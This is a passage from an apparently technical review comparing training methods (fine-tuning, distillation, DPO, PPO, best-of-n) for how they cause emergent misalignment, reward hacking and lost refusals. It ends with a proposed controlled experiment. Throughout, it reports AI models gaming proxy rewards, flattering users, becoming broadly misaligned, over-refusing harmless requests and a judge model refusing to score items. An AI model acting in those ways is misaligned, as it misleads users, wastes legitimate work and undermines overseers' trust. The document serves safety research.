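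The starting model mattered more with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning. The researchers repeated both experiments on "helpful-only" versions of the models, which OpenAI had trained without safety data. After supervised fine-tuning, the helpful-only and ordinary versions of GPT-4o were about equally misaligned. After reinforcement learning, the helpful-only o3-mini was much more misaligned than the ordinary one.

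They hypothesize that the starting model matters more for on-policy methods. As with reward hacks, reinforcement learning can amplify only answers the model already samples, and safety training makes malicious answers rarer. Supervised fine-tuning provides the bad answers in its training data, so the model's initial behavior matters less.

This comparison is a weak test of whether the training method matters, because the researchers used GPT-4o for supervised fine-tuning and o3-mini for reinforcement learning, and didn't match the amount of training. In the reinforcement learning runs, misalignment and incoherence both grew, so they chose the latest checkpoint that was still mostly coherent. The helpful-only models may have stayed coherent for longer, so their chosen checkpoints may have had more training, which would make them look more vulnerable.

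### Three ways to learn from the same misaligned teacher

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, controlled the comparison of methods more tightly. They relied on subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits. They first made a misaligned teacher by fine-tuning an ordinary model on narrow bad data, such as harmful medical advice. The student started as the ordinary model and learned from the teacher on harmless prompts, in one of three ways:

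- In supervised fine-tuning, the student imitates answers that the teacher wrote.
- In off-policy distillation, the student reads the same answers but learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token.
- In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers, and the teacher only provides the probability it would have given to each token the student chose.

In the first two methods, another model filtered out teacher answers that looked misaligned. All three methods used the same prompts, batch size and number of steps. For each method, the researchers tried a range of learning rates and reported the best result. The table shows the share of answers that were coherent but misaligned.

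| Model | Teacher | Supervised fine-tuning | Off-policy distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 49.8% | 27.1% | 39.7% | 38.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1% | 29.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 46.5% | 26.3% | 36.0% | 36.5% |

Misalignment passed to the student with every method, and more strongly with both kinds of distillation than with supervised fine-tuning. Both the method view and the amount view can explain this difference. All three methods move the student towards the same teacher, so a method that gets closer in the same number of steps also moves the student further from its starting point.

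The training updates show why distillation could get closer. At each position in an answer, off-policy distillation changes the student's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_{v} \pi_T(v)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v)$$

where $\pi_T(v)$ is the teacher's probability for token $v$ and $\pi_\theta(v)$ is the student's. Supervised fine-tuning uses $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v)$ for the one token that the teacher happened to write. Before any filtering, the average of this update over the teacher's possible tokens is exactly the distillation update. The two methods push in the same direction on average, but supervised fine-tuning gets a noisier signal from each answer. With only about 1,200 answers, that noise could account for much of the gap.

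In on-policy distillation, removing the student's misaligned answers before each update did not reduce misalignment (39.6% with the filter and 39.3% without it for Llama). The filter kept 80–85% of the samples. Training was therefore not simply amplifying rare misaligned answers that the student already gave. The teacher's probabilities must have carried the misalignment even in answers that looked harmless, so reading the training samples, which can reveal a reward hack, would not reveal this problem.

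#### Separating the teacher from the text

Distillation also lets researchers change the teacher and the text separately. Askin and colleagues took one Qwen teacher misaligned on medical tutoring and another misaligned on summarizing sports content, and used each to supervise students on answers written by either model. On medical tutoring questions, students of the medical teacher gave misaligned answers 65.2% or 61.5% of the time, depending on which model wrote the training answers. Students of the sports teacher did so 8.5% or 5.0% of the time. The teacher determined where the student became misaligned, and the source of the text made little difference.

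The Llama students picked up less misalignment when trained with math problems instead of general prompts, even though the researchers used over six times as many math answers. Misalignment fell from 57.6% to 25.6% for supervised fine-tuning and from 67.2% to 24.5% for on-policy distillation. With general prompts, on-policy distillation transferred more misalignment than supervised fine-tuning, but with math problems it did not.

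In the clearest test of direction, Askin and colleagues took a misaligned model and retrained it on 800 of the harmful examples that had misaligned it, this time using off-policy distillation from an aligned teacher. Misaligned answers fell from 75.3% to 3.3% in Llama and from 70.1% to 0.4% in Qwen. Supervised fine-tuning on these examples causes misalignment because it raises the probability of every harmful word. Distillation on the same text moves the model towards the teacher's probabilities, which are low for harmful words when the teacher is aligned. The direction of training therefore depends on the method as well as the text.

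### Why the broad solution may be easier to reach

Soligo, Turner and colleagues argue in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026) that, for a model trained on bad medical advice, general misalignment is an easier solution than learning to give bad advice only about medicine. Zhang and colleagues summarize the evidence as measures of efficiency and stability that favor the general solution.

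If efficiency means fitting the training data with a smaller change to the weights, a simplified model shows what follows. Suppose training can move the weights by an amount $g$ in a direction that makes harmful answers more likely on every topic, and by an amount $m$ in a direction that does so only for medicine. To fit the data, the two changes together must raise the tendency to give harmful medical answers by $s$:

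$$a\,g + b\,m = s$$

Here, $a$ and $b$ measure how strongly each direction affects medical answers. The smallest total change that fits the data is

$$g = \frac{a\,s}{a^2+b^2}, \qquad m = \frac{b\,s}{a^2+b^2}$$

If the general direction is three times as effective ($a=3$, $b=1$), then $g = 0.3s$ and $m = 0.1s$. The general direction then supplies 90% of the effect on medical answers, and that part also spreads to other topics. The total change has size $0.32s$, while a purely narrow solution needs a change of size $s$, about three times as large.

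A limit on the size of the weight change could therefore make things worse. In this example, a limit of $0.5s$ would allow the broadly misaligned model and rule out the narrow one. Early stopping reduces $s$, which makes the misalignment weaker but no narrower. A KL penalty on unrelated prompts would help more, because only the general direction changes the model's answers to those prompts. Zhang and colleagues say their results fit Soligo and colleagues' findings on KL regularization. Their explanation is that a model can't learn where to stop generalizing if its training data don't include clearly different examples.

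This account does not explain why misalignment appears late when models are trained on insecure code, since an easier general solution should appear early. The general direction may help a model less with writing insecure code than with giving bad medical advice, which would make the narrow solution more competitive for code. That fits the early onset on medical data, but no one has measured $a$ and $b$ for the two kinds of data.

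Researchers also disagree about whether there is one general direction. In earlier work, Soligo and colleagues extracted a "misalignment direction" from the activations of each of several models trained on different bad datasets. These directions were mostly similar, with cosine similarities above 0.8. Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned ones.

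Li and colleagues found similar directions only among datasets with a similar format. In an OLMo model with 32 billion parameters, the directions from bad medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned. Emergent misalignment may therefore have several directions, and a safeguard built for one may fail on another.

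### What each experiment isolates

| Experiment | What changed | What stayed the same | What remains mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure or insecure code (Schreiber and Goldstein) | Data | Model, method, training recipe | Distance from the starting model |
| Correct or incorrect advice (Wang and colleagues) | Data | Model, method, questions | Distance from the starting model |
| Checkpoints on insecure code (Schreiber and Goldstein) | Number of steps | Model, data, method | Growth in misalignment and the test's ability to detect it |
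| Learning schedules (Zhang and colleagues) | Path of training | Model, data, method | Little, but only one model and dataset |
| Supervised fine-tuning or RL (Wang and colleagues) | Method | Broad kind of bad behavior | Model, amount of training, form of feedback |
| Three ways to learn from a teacher (Askin and colleagues) | Method | Teacher, student, prompts, steps | Distance from the starting model |
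| Aligned or misaligned teacher (Askin and colleagues) | Direction | Student architecture, type of training | Starting weights, distance |

The evidence for direction is the strongest, because the same amount of training produced very different behavior when researchers changed the data or the teacher. The checkpoint and learning-rate experiments show that the amount of training affects how severe misalignment becomes once the data push the model towards it. The evidence for a separate effect of training method is weaker. Distillation transferred more misalignment than supervised fine-tuning in the same number of steps, but the students may have moved further from the starting model, and only measuring their KL divergence from it could separate the two explanations.

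## What confounds comparisons between methods, and what experiment would decide

When models trained with different methods fail at different rates, the method is only one possible cause. The researchers may have tuned one method more carefully, started training from different checkpoints, measured KL divergence differently for each model, or used a judge that makes more mistakes on one model than the other. Each of these can create an apparent difference between methods or hide a real one.

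### Unequal tuning

Every method has settings, such as the learning rate and the penalty $\beta$. A method with badly chosen settings looks worse than it is, and people who propose a new method have a reason to tune it more carefully than the methods they compare it with.

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2025) measures how large this effect can be. It compares eight offline preference methods, including DPO and IPO, on the same data. Two of them, ORPO and ASFT, originally had no $\beta$, so the paper adds one and tunes it. On a summarization task with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, tuning $\beta$ raised the win rate by 7.0 points for ORPO and 43.4 points for ASFT. All eight methods then won between 87.2% and 92.6% of comparisons, while the starting model won 35.6%. The best $\beta$ ranged from 0.00003 to 0.5, so using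 the same value for every method would have put several of them at a disadvantage.

Some differences between methods remained after tuning. On ArenaHard, an instruction-following benchmark, 8-billion-parameter Llama models trained with the four methods that use the gap between two answers won 19.0–21.5% of comparisons, while those trained with the four methods that score each answer separately won 13.5–17.3%. The same split appeared with a Mistral model, but results were mixed with a 3-billion-parameter Llama. All of these methods are offline, and none of the tests measured safety.

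PPO is harder to tune fairly because each run takes longer. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* that a PPO run on a 13-billion-parameter model took about three days and a DPO run nine hours. They also tried generating answers to 512 prompts at a time in PPO instead of 64. This cut training from 60 hours to 12 but lowered the average benchmark score from 61.7 to 61.1, a loss almost as large as PPO's 0.7-point lead over DPO in their main comparison.

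### Different starting models

ORPO originally started from a pretrained model and combined supervised and preference training in one stage, while DPO normally starts from a supervised fine-tuned model. When Gorbatovski and colleagues compared the two on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, DPO won 23.4% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark and one-stage ORPO won 14.8%. They then started ORPO from the supervised model too and dropped its supervised loss, and it won 24.1%. These two changes closed the whole gap. The starting model also affects KL, because KL measured from a pretrained model includes the changes made by supervised training.

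The data used in the supervised stage can change a safety result more than the choice of method does. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, trained a small Brazilian-Portuguese model to refuse harmful requests and varied the share of general data in the training mix. As that share rose from 10% to 50%, the refusal rate on harmless requests fell from 32.4% to 5.9%, or from 11 refusals to 2 on a test of only 34 prompts.

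The starting model can determine which method appears to hack its reward. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained four base models on the same helpfulness data with PPO, GRPO, DPO and A2C (a simpler relative of PPO). They looked for periods when the proxy reward rose while the win rate, judged by GPT-5-nano, stalled or fell. The table shows results for the three reinforcement learning methods with an unmodified reward.

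| Base model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Hacking, gradual decline | Hacking, then collapse | Mostly stable |
| Gemma2-9B | Hacking, then collapse | Hacking, then collapse | Mild late hacking |
| Llama3.1-8B | Hacking, then collapse | No clear hacking | Sustained hacking |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | No clear hacking | No clear hacking | No sustained hacking |

GRPO looks safer than A2C on Gemma2-9B but less safe on Llama3.1-8B. However, the learning rate and training length were adjusted for each combination of model and method, and the models weren't matched on KL. On Gemma2-2B, for example, PPO trained for half a pass through the data and GRPO for a fifth of a pass.

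### Different reward information

PPO and DPO can train on the same labels but use different information, because PPO has a reward model that scores any new answer, while DPO uses only the labeled pairs. Ivison and colleagues trained the same starting model with both methods on five preference datasets, using the same labeled data for both methods. On average, PPO scored 2.3 points higher than DPO on safety, which seems to agree with Xu and colleagues' finding that PPO was safer than plain DPO. The table shows the safety scores. The starting model scored 91.8.

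| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 67.3 | 79.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Nectar | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 91.9 | 91.8 |

Almost all of PPO's advantage over DPO comes from the Chatbot Arena data, which consist of volunteers' votes between chatbot answers. On the other four datasets, PPO scored 0.2 points lower on average. The researchers suggest that Chatbot Arena volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. Both methods learned this preference, but DPO's safety fell about twice as much as PPO's.

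Several explanations fit that gap. The reward model may have only partly learned the preference for toxic answers, in which case the PPO model would have learned less of it. DPO also made three passes through the data and PPO made one, so the DPO model may have moved further from the starting model. The paper doesn't report KL for these models, which would measure that distance.

The scale of the reward can also matter. Fu and colleagues argue that very large rewards destabilize the critic, the network that predicts reward in PPO and A2C, and so cause overly aggressive updates. When they used a sigmoid function to keep the reward between 0 and 1, PPO and A2C no longer collapsed on the models in the table. The change made less difference to GRPO, which has no critic. So some failures that look like reward hacking under a particular method may come partly from unstable training, which a developer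 can fix without changing the method.

### One-time selection and repeated updates

Best-of-n applies the reward model only once, whereas PPO keeps applying it to answers that earlier updates have changed, so an error in the reward model can compound during PPO.

The same reward model can also help best-of-n sampling and PPO by very different amounts. When Ivison and colleagues replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one, the average score for best-of-16 rose from 56.9 to 61.1, while PPO's rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. The two gains are only roughly comparable, because best-of-16 was tested only on long-form answers and the averages therefore cover different sets of benchmarks. Still, a researcher who ranked the reward models by their best-of-16 results would have expected a much larger gain from PPO.

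### Inconsistent measurements of KL

Two models that behave identically can have different reported KLs. PPO runs usually log the reverse KL, while the drop in the log-probability of preferred responses during DPO is closer to the forward KL. In the first refusal example, these were 0.51 and 0.37 nats, so a PPO model would seem to have moved almost 40% further than a DPO model that behaves the same way.

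The choice of prompts matters too. Gorbatovski and colleagues measured KL on validation prompts from their preference data and quality on a separate benchmark, which is reasonable for studying quality but not refusals. The standard formula for the KL of best-of-n also introduces error, especially for models that refuse in stock phrases.

#### Answer length

KL adds up over tokens, so longer answers accumulate more of it. In one of Fu and colleagues' experiments, PPO with an unmodified reward raised the average answer length on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 899 to 2,008 by the benchmark's measure.

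The methods also treat answer length differently. ORPO and ASFT divide an answer's log-probability by its length, but DPO doesn't. In the PPO setup of Ivison and colleagues, an answer that ran past the length limit received a large negative reward, a penalty that DPO lacks.

Limits on answer length can distort the test. Menezes and colleagues compared several models with a limit of 512 tokens, which cut off up to 32% of answers. The limit also allowed some models more text than others, because the models split words into tokens differently. The researchers doubled the limit and generated all the answers again.

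#### Temperature

Temperature controls how random a model's sampling is. At 1, the model samples from its own probabilities, and at 0 it always chooses the most likely token. In a simple case where one token decides whether a model refuses or complies, temperature can exaggerate or hide a difference between two models.

| Compliance at temperature 1 | At temperature 0.7 | At temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
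| 45% and 55% | 43% and 57% | 0% and 100% |
| 10% and 40% | 4% and 36% | 0% and 0% |

Sampling temperature can change the measured difference between two methods. At temperature 0, a model always picks its most likely token, so a 10-point difference in failure rate can grow to 100 points if the two rates are on either side of 50%, and a 30-point difference can disappear if both are on the same side. Published settings vary widely. Gorbatovski and colleagues measured KL at a temperature of 0.9, sampling only from the 40 most likely tokens, but ran ArenaHard at 0. Ivison and colleagues sampled PPO's training answers at 0.7. Excluding unlikely tokens also makes the KL estimate miss rare answers, where a new safety failure may first appear.

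### Training metrics that improve while answers stay the same

DPO's training metrics measure only how well the model ranks fixed pairs of answers. Menezes and colleagues describe a DPO run on an earlier version of their model, which complied with harmful requests. Each pair contained a good refusal and a harmful answer the model had given. After 153 steps, the model ranked almost every pair correctly, with an average reward margin of 1.03, but it refused none of 16 new harmful requests.

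They explain that the metric compares two complete answers, while the model's behavior depends on which tokens it chooses first. The numbers support this. The reward of the preferred refusals rose by 0.85 at $\beta = 0.1$, so if the logs use DPO's standard definition of reward, each refusal became about $e^{8.5} \approx 4{,}900$ times more likely. But a refusal that started with a probability of $10^{-20}$ would still almost never appear.

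The margin of 1.03 was also modest. The accuracy metric measures only whether the winner scores higher, not by how much. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this margin implies that 74% of annotators would prefer the winner, so the DPO loss could still fall.

The evidence is one run on a small model, and zero refusals out of 16 is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 19%. But two other DPO attempts also failed to make the models refuse, including one with about 28,400 pairs from other sources. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, DPO made refusals rarer.

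### Judge error

If a judge misses the same share of failures for every method, the measured difference between methods shrinks. If it misses different shares, it can create a difference where none exists. Suppose two models both fail on 20% of prompts. A judge that catches 90% of one model's failures and 50% of the other's would report failure rates of 18% and 10%.

Training methods can change the kinds of answers a model gives, so a grader may make more errors on one method's models than on another's. Menezes and colleagues used an automatic rule to detect refusals, and it marked six of their final model's 218 answers as failures. When they read the six answers, they found only one real failure and four refusals in wording the rule had missed. A method that changes how a model phrases its refusals could look less safe under such a rule. On another benchmark, their judge, a Claude model,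 refused to score two of the six safety questions regardless of the answer, so the reported averages covered only four questions. This went unnoticed in eight earlier reports.

A judge can also share the reward's biases. Ivison and colleagues trained their reward models on GPT-4's preferences and evaluated with AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 is the judge. As they weakened the KL penalty, the AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising while accuracy on math problems fell. If one method exploits those shared preferences more than another, the judge will score its outputs as better.

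Checking the judge against human labels helps, but the checks need to cover every method. Fu and colleagues had two people label 200 comparisons. The two people agreed with each other 78% of the time and with the judge, GPT-5-nano, about 75% of the time. But the answers came only from PPO with the bounded reward, so the check doesn't show whether the judge is equally reliable on the output of models that hack.

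### A proposed experiment

We propose an experiment that compares best-of-n, expert iteration, DPO and PPO, all starting from the same reference model. This model should refuse most harmful requests but not all, so that its safety can rise or fall.

The proxy reward is a bounded quality score plus a bonus whenever an answer endorses a user's false claim. The researchers write the false claims themselves, so they can check each answer against a key. The control reward is the quality score without the bonus. Best-of-n, expert iteration and PPO use the reward directly. For DPO, the researchers sample pairs of answers from the reference model and draw the preference labels from the Bradley–Terry formula, using the same reward.

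The experiment then measures two failures on new prompts. One is flattery, which the flawed reward encourages. The other is the model no longer refusing harmful requests. The training prompts contain no such requests, so neither reward deliberately encourages this failure, and if it appears it is a side effect.

The researchers would choose KL levels that best-of-n can reach, because $n$ is its only setting. By the usual formula, $n$ values of 4, 16, 64 and 256 give about 0.6, 1.8, 3.2 and 4.5 nats. The researchers would check these estimates against a large pool of samples. They would also save many checkpoints of each trained model and use the ones closest to those levels. Best-of-n needs too many samples at higher KLs, so the comparison at 10 and 30 nats would include only the trained methods.

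The main comparison matches models on average KL divergence on ordinary prompts. The researchers report KL on harmful prompts separately, which shows whether a method concentrates its changes on harmful requests. Matching on harmful prompts would be misleading, because KL on those prompts rises when a model stops refusing.

A second comparison uses the same checkpoints but matches them on proxy reward. This is needed because Gao and colleagues found that KL is a poor measure for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n. The proxy reward includes the bonus, so if two models have equal proxy reward, the one that flatters more must have a lower quality score.

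| Possible confound | Control |
|---|---|
| Tuning | Equal numbers of pilot runs per method, using only the control reward |
| Reward information | One score for all methods, plus an extra PPO run with a reward model trained on DPO's pairs |
| Starting model | The same supervised checkpoint for every run |
| KL measurement | Reverse KL per answer, on the same prompts for all methods |
| Answer length | A generous token limit, with length and KL per token reported |
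| Temperature | 1 for every test and KL estimate |
| Repeated updates | Expert iteration as a repeated counterpart to best-of-n |
| Training metrics | Conclusions only from newly generated answers |
| Judge error | An answer key for flattery, and human checks of refusals from every method |

#### How many runs it needs

The amount view predicts no difference between methods at the same KL, but a noisy experiment can also fail to find one. The researchers should therefore decide beforehand how small a difference counts as none, such as 5 percentage points. If failure rates vary between random seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points, then with five seeds per method, the 95% confidence interval for a difference extends about 5.8 points either way, too wide to show that two methods are equivalent. With ten seeds, it extends about 3.8 points. Running ten seeds for each combination of three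 trained methods and two rewards takes 60 training runs, plus the pilot runs.

#### What each view predicts

| View | Methods at the same KL | Flawed and control rewards at the same KL | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Same failure rates, which rise with KL | Same failure rates | Methods differ by more than 5 points at equal KL and at equal proxy reward, or the two rewards differ by more than 5 points at equal KL |
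| Method | Different failure rates, in a similar order at most KL levels | Each method's typical failure appears with both rewards | All methods stay within 5 points of each other on both failures at every KL level |
| Direction | Similar failures with all methods | Much more flattery with the flawed reward, even at low KL | Flattery rates with the two rewards stay within 5 points of each other at every KL level |

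The result could also support a combination of explanations. If flattery rises with KL under the flawed reward but stays flat under the control reward, both the direction and the amount of optimization matter. If only DPO loses refusals, and does so with both rewards, the training method would explain the loss of refusals but not the flattery. The results for Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B are a reason to repeat the experiment on a second model family before drawing a general conclusion.

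#### The closest published experiments

Gao and colleagues matched PPO and best-of-n on both KL and proxy reward, but they measured only answer quality and did not build a known flaw into the reward. Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training at equal KL, but they also measured only quality. *Countdown-Code* uses a reward with a known flaw and counts hacks exactly, but it makes no comparison at equal KL. Sharma and colleagues compared two scorers at the same $n$, which is close to using the control reward, but they did so only for best-of-n. Gao and colleagues' experiment would probably be the easiest to extend, by adding a second reward with a known flaw, two more training methods and a set of harmful prompts.
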